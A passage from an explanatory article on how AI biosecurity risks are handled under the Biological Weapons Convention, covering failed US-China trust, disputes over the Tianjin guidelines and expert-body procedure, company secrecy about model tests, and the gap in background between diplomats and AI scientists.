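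Kimmel also recalls a 2015 promise by both countries not to steal trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their own companies. The promise soon failed, and he thinks neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The BWC has a similar problem, because whether it bans work on a dangerous agent depends on the purpose of the work. A model tester may be able to establish what an AI system can do, but a diplomat still has to deal with a government that denies how it intends to use the system.

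Kimmel thinks talks can still be useful, but he wants governments to ask companies and researchers for evidence before negotiating. He also wants the AI safety community to adapt its proposals to officials who have sat through years of failed dialogue. He is sceptical of plans for a treaty or an agreed pause in training new models in the near future, and thinks exchanges of information about incidents are more realistic.

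### Politics, secrecy and professional background

These proposals assume that the two groups would achieve more if they understood each other better. A sceptic could reply that their different training is a minor obstacle compared with disputes between governments and company secrecy.

The dispute over the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct that Tianjin University helped write, supports the point about politics. INHR's recommendations, which both the Johns Hopkins centre and Tianjin University endorsed, call the guidelines a useful example. In August 2026 the BWC Working Group discussed whether to mention them. CBW Events reports that the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them, Iran wanted to "take note" of them, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". American and Chinese experts had agreed on the guidelines'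 value eight months earlier, so the delegates' difficulty was not a lack of scientific understanding.

Experts find it easier to agree because organisers choose whom to invite and nobody has to carry out the result. INHR notes that its text does not reflect the views of every participant. But the BWC's other recent disputes look much the same. In August 2026 only the United States declined to join an agreement on how the choice of scientific experts should reflect geography and gender. In February some delegations wanted the new science body to report by consensus, while others would accept a report that set out the experts' disagreements (CBW Events). More biologists at the meetings could explain why scientists need to be free to disagree, but they could not make a government give up its control over what the scientists report.

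Secrecy is also an obstacle, though a narrower one. Companies cannot describe their models' most worrying answers in a meeting open to every state party, since one of those states might be running a weapons programme. But Anthropic and OpenAI already publish long accounts of their biological tests, which any delegate can read. Trust is the harder problem, because a government that does not test models itself has to take the word of the company or a contractor it has paid, and 45 minutes of questions in Geneva would not change that. The proposed BWC science body might help if companies let its experts see some results in confidence, but neither the companies nor the states parties have agreed to this.

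Background still matters in smaller ways. Diplomats who need an introduction to AI are poorly placed to ask which safeguards a company had switched off for a test, or whether the volunteers in a trial were novices. Company scientists may bring findings that no delegation can turn into treaty language. Guthrie of CBW Events thinks the working group can reach agreement if all the delegations have the political will. If it does, somebody will have to choose up to 25 experts for the new committee and decide how many should know how to test an AI model.
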